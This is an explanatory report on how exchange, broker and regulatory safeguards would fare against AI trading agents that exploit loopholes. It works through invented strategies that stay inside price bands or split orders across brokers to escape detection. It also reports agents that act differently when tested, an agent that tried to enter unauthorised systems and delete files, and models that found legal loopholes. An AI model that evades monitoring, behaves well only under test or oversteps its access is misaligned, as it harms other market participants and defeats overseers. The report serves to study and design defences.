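| Cancelling trades | The London Metal Exchange (LME) cancelled a morning's nickel trades on 8 March 2022 | A disorderly market |

None of these four powers requires proof that somebody broke a rule, so all of them can apply to a lawful exploit. To issue its interim order, however, SEBI had to show a preliminary case that Jane Street had broken the law.

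Aiming these powers at the right conduct is the harder problem. A suspension stops everyone from trading, including investors who urgently need to sell. A ban on short sales would block an agent that sells borrowed shares to trigger margin calls, but not one that sells its own shares or uses a derivative. It would also obstruct market makers, who often sell borrowed shares to fill customers' orders. Ekkehart Boehmer and colleagues found that liquidity worsened for shares of the larger companies covered by the 2008 ban. Christopher Cox, who chaired the SEC at the time, later said the ban's costs appeared to outweigh its benefits.

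Product intervention looks like the best legal fit. The EU power covers financial practices as well as products, so in principle ESMA could ban a trading strategy. But it would first have to understand and describe the strategy, which takes time, and the wording could leave a loophole. ESMA also moved slowly against binary options. It warned investors about them in 2016 and announced a ban in March 2018, which took effect three months later.

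Cancelling trades takes away profits even from traders who broke no rule. On the morning of 8 March 2022, the price of nickel more than doubled in a few hours, to over $100,000 a tonne. The London Metal Exchange stopped trading at 8:15 a.m. and cancelled every trade since midnight, worth about $12 billion. Two firms, one of them a Jane Street company, sued over their lost profits, but the English courts ruled for the exchange in 2023 and 2024. But traders who fear cancellation may withdraw when they are most needed, as some market makers did in May 2010.

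Even the LME needed hours. In a cascade that lasts minutes, only automatic trading pauses are fast enough.

### Could AI compress a crisis into minutes?

The economists Jon Danielsson, of the London School of Economics, and Andreas Uthemann, of the Bank of Canada, think AI will make financial crises faster. They argue that an institution facing a shock has to choose between running (selling assets or withdrawing money) and staying (holding on or buying). The wrong choice can bankrupt the institution, so one that expects others to run has to run before them. AI can analyse the situation and decide much faster than people. If AI systems choose to run, a crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours.

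The two economists add that faster reactions and larger price impact can turn a once-survivable shock into a crisis. In the earlier feedback model, speed alone makes a fall faster but not larger. The fall becomes larger if the selling finishes before slower buyers arrive, because their purchases would have limited each round.

This argument depends on AI having the authority to act, which few firms have given it so far. Contracts and payment systems also limit how fast some parts of a crisis can move. When British pension funds had to find collateral in 2022, for example, it took them days. Crises can move fast without AI, however. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender, withdrew $42 billion in a single day. That run makes the prediction about speed more believable, but it also suggests that AI would continue an existing trend.

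It is much less certain that AI would choose to run. If the systems stay, their speed helps to end the panic, and in Hansen and Lee's experiment language models followed the crowd less than people did until the researchers told them that herding would be profitable. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, point out that financial crises are rare and differ from one another, which makes it hard to train models on them. This limits the AI that supervisors might use to keep up. It also means a firm's own AI could face its first real crisis with little relevant experience and make the wrong choice very quickly.

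## Safeguards at exchanges and trading firms

Regulators and exchanges wrote most of today's safeguards after accidents, so the controls look for orders that are too big and prices that move too fast. A lawful exploit may involve neither. Three invented strategies help to compare the controls:

- **Sudden attack:** an agent sells borrowed shares in one company to set off margin calls, and the price falls 8% in 20 seconds.
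- **Slow drain:** an agent moves prices by about 0.1% at a time, earns a little on each trade and repeats this thousands of times over six weeks.
- **Split strategy:** an agent sells shares through two brokers and holds a derivative on another exchange that gains when the shares fall. Every order is an ordinary size, and nobody outside the agent's firm sees more than one part.

### Pauses for the whole market

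The US market-wide circuit breakers measure how far the S&P 500 index has fallen since the previous day's close. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an official guide for investors, gives three thresholds, and JD Supra gives the length of the pauses:

| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute pause | Trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute pause | Trading continues |
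| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The share and futures exchanges coordinate these pauses to avoid a repeat of 2016, when sterling futures stopped trading but the currency market continued. On 6 May 2010, the S&P 500 was down by as much as 8.6%, so the current rule would have stopped trading near the bottom. The rule in force at the time required a larger fall.

These market-wide circuit breakers offer almost no protection against an attack on one company. Even a company that makes up 7% of the index would have to lose all its value to lower the index by the 7% needed to trigger a halt. The threshold is also the same regardless of how fast the index falls. A 7% decline over five hours stops the whole market, but a 6% drop in one minute does not if the index had barely moved earlier that day.

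### Price bands for single shares

American exchanges also limit how far each share's price can move within a few minutes. The system, called limit up-limit down (LULD), sets the limits around the average price of the share's trades over the previous five minutes. According to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), shares of large companies cannot trade more than 5% above or below that average, and those of most smaller ones cannot trade more than 10% above or below it. The limits are wider for shares priced at $3 or less, and they double for large companies in the last 25 minutes of the day.

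Suppose a large company's reference price is $25, so its bands are at $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest offer to sell drops to $23.75, the share enters a limit state for up to 15 seconds. The limit state ends early if buyers accept that offer or the seller cancels it. If neither happens, trading in the share pauses across the US for five minutes.

Shares and funds entered 97,195 limit states in 2025. Of these, 10,763 led to trading pauses, and the number of pauses was 22.5% higher than in 2024. Few pauses affected large companies, whose roughly 1,000 shares had a combined total of fewer than one pause a day, compared with about 30 a day for some 4,400 shares in smaller companies. The committee found no need to adjust the price bands, but its figures show how often the bands came into use, not whether prices were better afterwards.

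An agent can move a price and profit from it while staying inside the bands. In the earlier margin-call example, the agent pushed the invented share from £10.00 to £9.50 and made £369. That fall is exactly 5%, so even the tighter American band would have allowed every trade.

A steady decline can go much further, because the reference price follows it down. If a share's trades are evenly spaced, the five-minute average lags the current price by about two and a half minutes. A share that loses 1.5% a minute stays less than 5% below its reference price, even with delays in updating that price, so it can lose 26% in 20 minutes without touching a band.

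### Whether pauses calm a market

A pause should help if it gives buyers time to arrive. In the earlier feedback model, where each 1% fall causes a further *k*%, an initial 1% fall grows to 10% when *k* is 0.9. Suppose trading pauses after seven rounds, when the price is down about 5%, and bargain hunters arrive during the pause and lower *k* to 0.6. The total fall is then about 6%. But if lenders issue margin calls during the pause and traders return ready to sell, *k* may be just as high when trading resumes.

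The price bands were tested most severely on 24 August 2015. American shares opened sharply lower after heavy falls in China, but the S&P 500 never fell 7%, so the market-wide breakers were not triggered. The bands caused 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds, according to SEC staff. One large fund that holds the shares in the S&P 500 fell as much as 26%, while the index was down only about 5%.

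The pauses probably contributed to that gap. Market makers normally use arbitrage to keep a fund's price in line with the value of the shares it holds. That morning many of those shares had not opened or were paused, so market makers could neither value the funds reliably nor hedge their purchases. The bands also didn't cap the total fall, because after each pause the fund could fall again from a new reference price. Under rules adopted later, exchanges extend the pause if buyers and sellers are still far apart, and gradually widen the range of acceptable opening prices.

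China's experience in January 2016 was worse. Its new rule paused the market for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index of large companies fell 5%, and closed it for the day at 7%. On 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the index reached both thresholds. On 7 January it fell 5% within a quarter of an hour of opening and reached the 7% threshold a minute or two after trading resumed, so the market closed less than half an hour after it opened. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

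Many people blamed the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a pause and so help to trigger it. Suppose *k* is 0.85, so a market would fall 6.7% without a breaker. If fear of being unable to sell later raises *k* to 0.9, the market heads for a 10% fall and triggers a 7% breaker that it would not otherwise have reached. China's thresholds made this fear reasonable, because after the first pause, another fall of two percentage points would stop trading until the next day.

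Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model that traders may bring their orders forward when they expect a trading halt. In a more recent model, Hui Chen and colleagues found that a circuit breaker makes prices more volatile near the threshold that triggers it and more likely to reach that threshold, although it also narrows the day's overall price range.

The evidence from real markets is mixed, because a price close to its limit is usually there for a reason that would keep moving it in the same direction even without the limit. Chinese investors in 2016, for example, were also worried about a weakening currency and the end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. David Cho and colleagues found that the prices of Taiwanese shares, which had daily limits, rose faster as they approached the upper limit. They found only weak signs of a similar effect near the lower limit, where it would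 appear in a panic.

The American breakers did better in March 2020, during the pandemic sell-off. The 7% threshold stopped trading on four days that month, and Moomoo's *What is Circuit Breakers?* lists only one earlier market-wide halt, in October 1997. The index kept falling after some of the pauses, but its losses never reached 13%. A group set up by the exchanges concluded that the pauses had calmed the market without causing harm, and in 2021 the New York Stock Exchange asked the SEC to make the rules permanent. The exchanges were judging their own rule, and nobody can know how those days would have gone without it. Still, the comparison with China suggests that widely spaced thresholds are safer than close ones.

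A trading agent could also learn to exploit pauses. If it could predict them, it might sell just before everyone else, or push a share into a pause so that a rival could not hedge a derivative. No experiment or case described so far shows an agent doing this, but the thresholds are public and mechanical, so an agent could learn them easily.

### Limits on orders before they reach the exchange

Pre-trade limits block an order before it reaches the exchange, whereas circuit breakers act after prices have moved. In the US, SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, requires the broker whose connection the trader uses to apply these limits. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) sets out what the broker's systems must prevent, including orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit and orders that appear to be mistakes.

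The rule sets no numerical limits. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that each broker chooses its own limits using reasonable business judgement and must be ready to justify them. The broker must check each customer's total exposure as well as the price and size of single orders. It must also keep control of the settings, so a customer can't raise its own limit. The SEC imposed its first penalty under this rule on Knight Capital, for the firm's 2012 trading error.

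These checks work well against a faulty program that sends far too many orders. They are less useful against an agent that is working as intended, because a credit limit is based on what the broker could lose, and the losses from a lawful exploit fall on other people. A well-funded agent can set off the sudden attack with an order that its broker would have no reason to reject.

The split strategy gets round the limits more easily. If two brokers each block orders above £6,000, an agent can pass both checks by sending each broker half of a £9,969 sale. Even within one broker, separate systems may miss the total. FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, says in its guidance *Market Access Rule* that its examiners have found this failure, along with limits that don't suit the firm's business and missing post-trade reviews for manipulation. The SEC's rule also leaves out ordinary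 futures, so the futures part of a strategy that spans shares and futures comes under different controls.

FINRA also describes a more promising practice at some firms, which check an order's likely market impact against the share's usual trading volume and monitor the combined effect of the small orders that make up a large one. These checks measure something much closer to harm, but a limit on impact tight enough to catch price moves of 0.1% would also block a lot of ordinary trading.

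### Testing and kill switches

European rules reach further into the firm. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, applies to algorithmic trading under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets. The UK has kept a version of it. A firm must take these steps:

| When | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Before launch | Test the algorithm away from the live market, and set limits on its orders and positions |
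| Before each order | Check price, value, volume and the number of messages sent |
| During trading | Have the trader and an independent risk team watch for disorder, with alerts within five seconds |
| In an emergency | Cancel any or all waiting orders at once |
| By the next trading day | Produce alerts about possible manipulation |

The tests must ensure that an algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. Testing is the only control here that could catch a lawful exploit before it does damage, but whether it does depends heavily on the test market. Mizuta's program learned to manipulate prices only when other traders responded to it, so a firm that tested it on past prices alone would see nothing wrong. The regulation's annual stress test wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it checks whether the firm's systems can handle twice their recent peak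 in messages and trades.

An agent that keeps learning can also change after it has passed its tests. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets authority, suggests that firms test again whenever they retrain a machine-learning component. It warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large, untested change. It also tells firms to apply their size limits to a whole order as well as to the pieces an algorithm cuts it into.

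ESMA wrote it partly in response to Citigroup's mistaken order of May 2022, which shows that controls can be in place and still fail. According to the FCA, the bank had no hard block (a limit that traders can't override) that would have rejected the whole basket of shares, and its live monitoring was too slow to pass on alerts. GRIP's *FCA shares findings following UK review of algorithmic trading controls* reports that the FCA later reviewed ten firms that trade with their own money. Most understood their duties, but CMS's *FCA: Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* says their compliance varied significantly.

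A kill switch cancels a trader's or algorithm's orders and stops it from sending more. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that one decision must be enough to withdraw all of a firm's orders or any part of them, though the firm doesn't need a single button for this. The switch works only on orders that haven't traded yet, so it can't reverse an agent's completed sales or cancel the margin calls that followed.

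A kill switch can make a cascade slightly worse. In the margin-call example, the agent had a bid for 1,000 shares at £9.60. If its owner had used the kill switch just after the first sale, that bid would have disappeared, and the indebted investors would have sold those 1,000 shares at £9.50 instead. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder, which is hard to guarantee if the algorithm supplies many of the market's bids.

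The owner also needs a reason to use the switch. A five-second alert helps when a program is losing money or flooding an exchange with orders, but an agent running the slow drain makes steady profits and sets off no obvious alarm. RTS 6 requires surveillance for manipulation as the law defines it, and that surveillance may not flag a strategy outside the definition.

### Cancelling clearly erroneous trades

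US exchanges can cancel a trade if its price was clearly wrong. They chose the 60% cut-off for cancelling trades in the 2010 flash crash only after the crash, so traders could not know beforehand which trades would stand. The exchanges then fixed thresholds in advance. To be cancelled during the normal trading day, a trade generally has to be at least 10% away from the reference price for shares up to $25, 5% for those up to $50 and 3% for those above $50. The thresholds double outside those hours. A trader normally has 30 minutes to ask for a review.

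Since 2022, exchanges have mostly let daytime trades stand if they were made within the price bands. This eases the fear of cancellation that kept some market makers away in May 2010, but it also leaves cancellation as little added protection against an agent that stays within the bands. In the invented example, the investors who sold to meet margin calls would have no claim, since £9.50 was a permitted price and nobody had made a mistake.

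### Frequent batch auctions

Some economists propose changing how exchanges match orders so that traders profit less from speed. Most exchanges trade continuously, so the first order to arrive gets the trade. When news lowers a share's value, a market maker's old bid is too high until they cancel it. Fast traders race to sell to that bid, and a lead of a few millionths of a second can decide who wins. The market maker covers these losses by charging everyone a wider gap between buying and selling prices.

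In a 2015 paper, Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied the race among traders to exploit brief price gaps between E-mini futures and a fund that tracks the same index. Faster technology cut the typical duration of these gaps from 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit from each one barely changed. They estimated that the gaps were worth about $75 million a year for that pair alone. They proposed that exchanges collect orders and hold an auction at short intervals, such as every tenth of a second.

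Suppose three buyers and three sellers send orders during one interval. The buyers want 300 shares at up to £10.04, 200 at up to £10.02 and 300 at up to £10.00. The sellers offer 200 shares at £9.98 or more, 400 at £10.02 or more and 300 at £10.03 or more. The exchange adds up the orders at each price:

| Price | Shares buyers would take | Shares sellers would supply | Shares that could trade |
|---|---|---|---|
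| £10.04 | 300 | 900 | 300 |
| £10.03 | 300 | 900 | 300 |
| £10.02 | 500 | 600 | 500 |
| £10.00 | 800 | 200 | 200 |
| £9.98 | 800 | 200 | 200 |

More shares can trade at £10.02 than at any other price, so all 500 trade at that price. The seller who asked for only £9.98 gets £10.02 too. The seller who asked for £10.02 sells only 300 of their 400 shares, because supply at that price exceeds demand. It makes no difference which orders arrived first during the interval.

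An advantage of one thousandth of a second now matters only if news arrives in the last thousandth of a second before an auction, which happens 1% of the time. Even then, several fast traders who want to sell to the same outdated bid must compete on price, which pushes the auction price down towards the share's new value.

Later evidence confirms that the races are expensive. Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill studied the London Stock Exchange's message records and found about one race a minute in each large company's shares. The races made up roughly a fifth of trading volume, and they estimated that ending them would cut the cost of liquidity by 17%. There is much less evidence on whole markets that use batch auctions. Taiwan's exchange held auctions every few seconds until March 2020, then switched to continuous trading. In Europe, short auctions run alongside continuous markets.

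One objection is that an exchange can't easily change alone, because traders who profit from speed can take their orders elsewhere. Another is that a trader who buys in an auction may want to hedge immediately in a market that runs on a different timetable.

Among lawful exploits, the auctions would help mainly against strategies that depend on being first or on misleading other traders. The proposed design hides orders during each interval, so a spoofer would have to leave an order in at least one auction and risk a trade. But a 20-second cascade of margin calls would continue through 200 auctions, and an agent could still sell heavily in the auction that sets a derivative's settlement price.

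### Deliberate delays

The American exchange IEX, which the SEC approved in 2016, uses a simpler method. Incoming orders travel through about 60 kilometres of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. Some orders waiting at IEX automatically follow the best price in the wider market, and IEX updates these without the delay. A fast trader who sees the price change elsewhere therefore can't trade against such an order at its old price.

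The effects of a delay depend on which orders it applies to. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began delaying traders who wanted to accept a waiting order, but let many market makers change their orders without delay. Haoming Chen and colleagues found that this protected market makers on Alpha, who could withdraw their orders when they saw large trades on other exchanges, but raised trading costs across the market. Critics also argue that such delays make displayed prices less reliable, because an order may be withdrawn while another trader's attempt to accept it is delayed.

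Neither design offers much protection against a crash. The sudden attack lasts more than 50,000 times as long as IEX's delay.

### Which controls stop which strategy

| Control | Sudden attack | Slow drain | Split strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker | No | No | No, unless the whole index falls |
| Price bands | Pause it in a large company's shares, after a 5% fall | No | Only if the shares move far enough |
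| Pre-trade limits | Only if the orders are unusually large | Rarely | Rarely, since each broker sees part |
| Testing | Possibly, if the test market responds to the agent | Possibly, on the same condition | Only if the test includes every market involved |
| Kill switch | Cancels later orders but not the cascade | Yes, once someone recognises the pattern | Yes, once someone at the firm recognises it |
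| Cancelling trades | Only those at extreme prices | No | No |
| Batch auctions | Little effect | If the profit comes from speed or misleading orders | Little effect |
| Deliberate delay | No | If the profit comes from speed | No |

An 8% fall in a smaller company's shares would stay within their 10% band, so the sudden attack would be easiest where liquidity is already low. No automatic control reliably stops the slow drain, because each of its trades looks normal. Only the agent's own firm, which profits from the split strategy, can see all of it.

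The market-wide breaker, the price bands and the cancellation rules all respond to large price moves, so a strategy that avoids one will probably avoid the others. Combining them therefore helps less than combining independent controls would. If three independent controls each had a 50% chance of catching a strategy, it would get past all three about 12% of the time. A firm would gain more by adding a different kind of check, such as a test in a market that responds to the agent.

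### Overnight trading and markets without a common pause

The daytime controls cover a shrinking part of the trading week. Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange's Arca platform and other US exchanges chose 6 December 2026 to begin trading 23 hours a day, five days a week, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Overnight trading through brokers and private venues made up 0.8% of volume in the second quarter of 2026, and analysts expect the gaps between buying and selling prices to be wider overnight than during the day. Moving a price overnight should therefore take much less money.

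The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) temporarily allows looser price bands from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. These bands stay fixed as the price moves. Suppose a share closes at $100 and its last trade before 7:45 p.m. is at $98. The lower band is 20% below the lower of those prices, at $78.40, and the upper band is 20% above the higher one, at $120. An agent could move the price anywhere between the bands, and reaching one would not automatically pause trading. The share's main exchange can choose to halt trading in it, and the halt then lasts until the overnight session ends.

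Neither the daytime nor the overnight bands apply between 4 a.m. and 9:30 a.m., or in the evening before the overnight session. The exchanges ended the overnight bands at 4 a.m. because companies often publish results before the market opens and prices need room to respond. The market-wide circuit breakers don't cover the night or these gaps either, since they measure falls only during regular hours, as Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) explains. Lenders and derivatives exchanges could remove much of the incentive to move prices at night by not using overnight prices to value collateral or settle contracts.

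Crypto exchanges trade all week, and no common rule requires them to pause at the same time. During the cascade of October 2025, each exchange followed its own rules for closing customers' positions. If one exchange had paused alone, its customers could not have sold or added collateral there while prices kept falling elsewhere. In decentralised finance, some developers can pause their own contracts, but only between transactions, so they cannot interrupt an exploit that uses a flash loan, which starts and finishes within a single transaction.

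## Safeguards in the AI, the rulebook and supervision

An agent running the slow drain or the split strategy can pass every check an exchange or broker applies. Some officials and researchers therefore want to change what the agent learns, how regulators write rules, or what supervisors can see. Most of these ideas come from speeches and research papers, and hardly anyone has tested them on agents trading in real markets.

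### Training an agent on the rulebook

In 2022 the AI company Anthropic published a training method that uses a written list of principles, called a constitution. A language model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against one of the principles and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. They then have a model compare pairs of answers by the same principles, and train the first model to produce answers like those judged better. Anthropic reported that this made its model less harmful without making it less helpful.

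Hall suggested that regulators or trading venues could require an agent such as Flo to treat their rulebook as its constitution. Each firm would have to adapt the rules to its own model. It would also have to keep repeating the training, because neural networks can lose what they learned earlier as they learn new things.

Anthropic's method needs a model that can read and write. A network that turns prices directly into orders can't criticise its own trades in words, so a firm could instead have a language model review the trades it makes in a simulated market and deduct points for violations. This should work reasonably well for known offences such as spoofing, which a reviewer can recognise from the rulebook.

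Training an AI to follow the text of the rules works badly when the text has a gap. An agent that perfectly obeyed the clock-minute limit in the earlier example could still sell 2,000 shares in two seconds. The training might even make the agent more likely to exploit such loopholes, because it rules out illegal ways to earn the same money. In the SocioHack experiment, the model had the rules in its prompt and found loopholes anyway.

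Hall proposes that firms update the training whenever they discover that an agent's behaviour departs from what the regulator intended. A constitution could also state purposes, such as "do not sell faster than the order book can refill". An agent that followed this purpose would sell 1,000 shares and make £250 instead of £400. But somebody has to think of each purpose beforehand, and the reviewer has to notice when a strategy defeats it. In SocioHack, the model flagged only 37% of its own loopholes.

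Hall also wants tests to show that an agent values compliance itself "rather than just not getting caught". A firm could give an agent the same chance to profit from a violation in two simulated markets, one with surveillance and one without. If the agent complies only under surveillance, it has learned to avoid detection. An agent with a lawful exploit could pass this test easily, since it has no violation to hide.

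### Adding market stability to the objective

Instead of listing forbidden actions, developers could make harm count against the agent's score. Breeden raised the possibility of building public policy goals into agents' objectives in June 2026. She had mentioned it almost three months earlier in Breeden's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, as something the Bank of England's simulations could explore. Neither document gives a formula, but the simplest would be:

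score = profit − *w* × harm

Here *w* is the weight on harm. In the clock-minute example, an agent that sells *x* thousand shares makes £300*x* − £50*x*². Suppose the sale also costs other traders £100*x*², and the exchange has no limit on sales. The score is then 300*x* − 50*x*² − 100*wx*², which is highest when *x* = 3/(1 + 2*w*).

| Weight *w* | Shares sold | Agent's profit | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
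| 0 | 3,000 | £450 | £900 |
| 0.5 | 1,500 | £337.50 | £225 |
| 1 | 1,000 | £250 | £100 |
| 10 | 143 | £42 | £2 |

A weight of 1 treats a pound lost by others like a pound gained by the firm, but the harm from a sale depends on the state of the market. If market makers have withdrawn and many investors are close to a margin call, the same sale might do ten times as much damage. An agent trained on figures from calm markets would still sell 1,000 shares, making £250 for the firm while others lost £1,000. Raising the weight to 10 would prevent this, but the agent would then hardly trade in calm markets, and prices would take longer to reflect news. The ideal penalty would rise as the market became more fragile, but setting it would require an estimate of the feedback *k*, which nobody can observe directly.

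A large enough derivatives contract can outweigh a harm penalty of any fixed weight. In the earlier formula for an agent with a contract on *D* shares, the best sale was λ*D*/2*c*. If selling *q* shares also does harm of *hq*², a penalty with weight *w* reduces the best sale to λ*D*/2(*c* + *wh*), but doubling the contract still doubles the sale.

The developers could fix this by counting the bank's loss on the contract as harm. At a weight of 1, that loss would cancel the agent's gain and remove its incentive to manipulate. But most profitable trades leave someone worse off than if they had not traded, and an agent penalised for all such losses would have little reason to trade. Someone has to decide which losses are unfair, which has been a difficult question in manipulation law for decades.

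The agent also needs a measure of harm that a computer can calculate, such as volatility in the minute after each trade. The agent might then learn to cause price moves that begin 61 seconds after a trade, or that happen in a market the measure doesn't cover. The same measure would penalise a trader who pushed a wrong price towards the right one.

Firms are unlikely to adopt a meaningful penalty voluntarily, because an agent with a penalty weight of 1 makes £250 while a rival's makes £450. A regulator could require the penalty, but it would have to check how each firm had trained its agent. Cartea's earlier model supports the idea that penalties can deter manipulation, since a large enough expected fine stopped the simulated trader from spoofing. But in SocioHack, heavier penalties did little, because exploiting the loopholes did not incur them.

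### Testing for hidden incentives

Hall proposes testing agents in simulated markets with other agents that learn and respond. Firms usually stress-test a strategy to check whether it would survive a shock. Hall also wants firms to check whether anything in the agent's learned goals would lead it to make a shock worse.

One way to test whether an agent amplifies a shock is to run the same shock with and without it. If the price falls 4% without the agent and 6% with it, the agent has amplified the fall by a factor of 1.5. The firm would repeat the test with larger shocks and more borrowing, and check whether the agent's profit rises with the amplification. If the factor stays near 1 in mild shocks and jumps in severe ones, the agent has the hidden tendency that Hall imagined in Flo.

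Tests that use random scenarios can easily miss rare harmful behaviour. A set of 1,000 runs has about an 86% chance of revealing behaviour that appears in one scenario in 500, but only about a 10% chance if it appears in one in 10,000. Hall therefore recommends adversarial tests, in which people or programs search for the conditions that produce the worst behaviour. These tests need fewer runs but may turn up conditions that no real market would produce. Hall adds that testing must continue after launch, because agents can forget their training or change as other agents influence what they learn.

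Mizuta's experiment and the planning study suggest that simulated markets can reveal manipulation, provided the other traders respond. There is also some evidence that firms act on bad test results. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, describes an example in the consultation draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). A large bank postponed a machine-learning model for its trading business because the model did not consistently beat the existing one in tests and its training data were unrepresentative. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports another example, in which testers at a life insurer manipulated AI agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete files. In both cases the problem threatened the firm itself, and a firm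 has less reason to test for strategies that make it money at other people's expense.

Tests are also less reliable if an agent can recognise them. Breeden cites evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use. Software can do this without AI, as Volkswagen showed when it admitted in 2015 that it had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. A language model might recognise a simulated market from invented company names or unusually regular prices. A simpler network could learn to respond differently to patterns in simulated and real prices without having any concept of a test.

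Suppose 20 of 200 agents are harmful, and a test catches 90% of harmful agents and passes all the others. Two harmful agents get through, so about one in 91 of those that pass is harmful. If half the harmful agents detect the test and behave well during it, 11 get through, and the figure rises to about one in 17.

Developers can make a test more realistic by replaying real market data, but the recorded traders don't respond to the agent's orders. Developers can also start an agent with small positions in the live market and compare its behaviour with the test results. This helps, but a strategy that is profitable only at a large scale may not appear until the firm raises the position limits.

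Hall describes a more cautious design that firms were already using in 2024. They used deep learning to find trading signals, then put those signals into simpler, more predictable programs. A system that only does research can't learn by trial and error from the effects of its own orders. It could still suggest an exploit, but a person would have to write it into the program, and would probably understand it.

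### Searching draft rules for loopholes

Regulators could also use the kind of search that finds loopholes for traders. Liu and colleagues propose using reinforcement learning to test a rule before it takes effect. A regulator would simulate the draft rule, train a model to score highly under it, and ask experts which of the resulting strategies would work. It would then revise the draft and repeat the search.

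In a SocioHack run on a version of American drug-patent law, the first patch closed a loophole that let drug companies delay cheaper rivals with successive 30-month stays. Congress closed the same loophole in 2003. The next patches limited payments to rivals for staying out of the market, a practice the Supreme Court opened to legal challenge in 2013. Later patches resembled restrictions in bills that Congress has not passed. Searching for loopholes before adopting the law might therefore have warned legislators about problems that took them decades to address. But the model's training data may have described those reforms, and Liu and colleagues say the patches tend to follow the order of the real reforms but won't always do so.

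A market rule would be harder to simulate because the value of a loophole depends on how other traders respond. Specialists would also have to check each strategy. If a search produced 60 strategies and each took a day to check, one round would take 60 days of specialist work. The specialists can't leave the checking to the models, which were poor at spotting broken tax strategies.

The search would also miss some gaps. Suppose a draft has ten, and the search has a 61% chance of finding each, independently of the others. About four would remain on average, and the chance of finding all ten would be less than 1%. Traders could then run their own search on the published rule, with real profits as feedback. The regulator's search would still be worthwhile, because the regulator could close the gaps that similar tools find most easily. The regulator would have to keep the results secret until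 it had revised the draft.

### Broad standards instead of precise limits

A regulator could replace a precise limit with a standard, such as a ban on selling in a way that unreasonably damages other people's ability to trade. Such a standard would not depend on clock minutes, so selling 2,000 shares in two seconds would be open to challenge however the trader timed the orders.

British regulators have used broad standards to penalise a trading strategy that was close to a lawful exploit. On 2 August 2004, Citigroup's traders in London sold about €11 billion of European government bonds in 18 seconds, on an electronic platform where dealers had committed to keep quoting prices. Prices fell, and the bank bought back nearly €4 billion of bonds more cheaply, making about £10 million. The Financial Services Authority, the UK regulator at the time, brought no market abuse case, but it found that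 the bank had breached general duties to act with care and to control its business properly. In June 2005 it took away the profit and added a £4 million penalty.

The case shows that a broad duty can apply to trades that manipulation law doesn't clearly cover. But the penalty came almost 11 months after the trades, so it could only deter later attempts. An agent trained on profit would not be deterred unless its developers included such penalties in its training score.

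The uncertainty would raise costs for honest traders. Suppose a pension fund thinks that a large, urgent sale has a one in 200 chance of leading to an investigation that would cost it £2 million. This adds £10,000 to the expected cost of the sale, even if the fund is certain to be cleared. The fund might sell more slowly or hold fewer shares. Market makers might also trade less in a crisis, because regulators are most likely to question decisions made then.

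Tax law offers one way to limit this problem. Since 2013, the UK has had a general anti-abuse rule for tax arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". The tax authority must ask an independent panel for its opinion before applying the rule. A similar test for trading would protect conduct that experienced traders could reasonably defend. But a panel might find it hard to judge a strategy that no human had used before.

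Regulators could also list safe conduct in advance, such as sales below 5% of a share's daily volume. This would help honest traders but create another threshold for an agent to exploit. A more balanced approach is to keep precise limits for everyday trading and use the broad standard for harmful conduct that those limits miss. If nobody had anticipated a strategy, the first penalty could be an order to stop using it and return the profits. That would be fairer than a fine and would remove most of the reward, though it would not compensate for harm larger than the profit.

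### Faster temporary rules

A temporary rule could close a loophole before the regulator finishes consulting on a permanent one. Some regulators already have limited powers of this kind. The SEC can issue emergency orders that last ten business days and extend them to a total of 30 calendar days. The FCA can restrict a product for up to 12 months without consulting first, a power intended mainly to protect consumers.

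In the earlier example of a slow strategy that cost other traders £1 million a day, the regulator took 50 days to decide and act. A temporary rule that took five days would save £45 million of the £400 million total. It would not shorten the 350 days the regulator spent noticing and understanding the strategy, and it would come too late to stop a strategy that does its damage within minutes.

Making rules quickly also makes mistakes more likely. Regulators consult partly because traders can point out when a draft would block useful trading or leave an obvious gap. If regulators often issued temporary rules, firms would have to keep reprogramming and retesting their algorithms, and each change would risk a new error. An expiry date limits the damage from a bad rule, but an agent could wait for a good rule to expire.

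### Stopping faulty AI across the market

Breeden has asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Ordinary circuit breakers stop everyone from trading, but a narrower version would stop only the programs that used the faulty model.

To do this, exchanges would need to know which model generated each order. EU firms already attach codes to orders to identify the algorithms responsible. But two firms can use different codes for agents built on the same model, so the authorities would also need a register linking the codes to the models.

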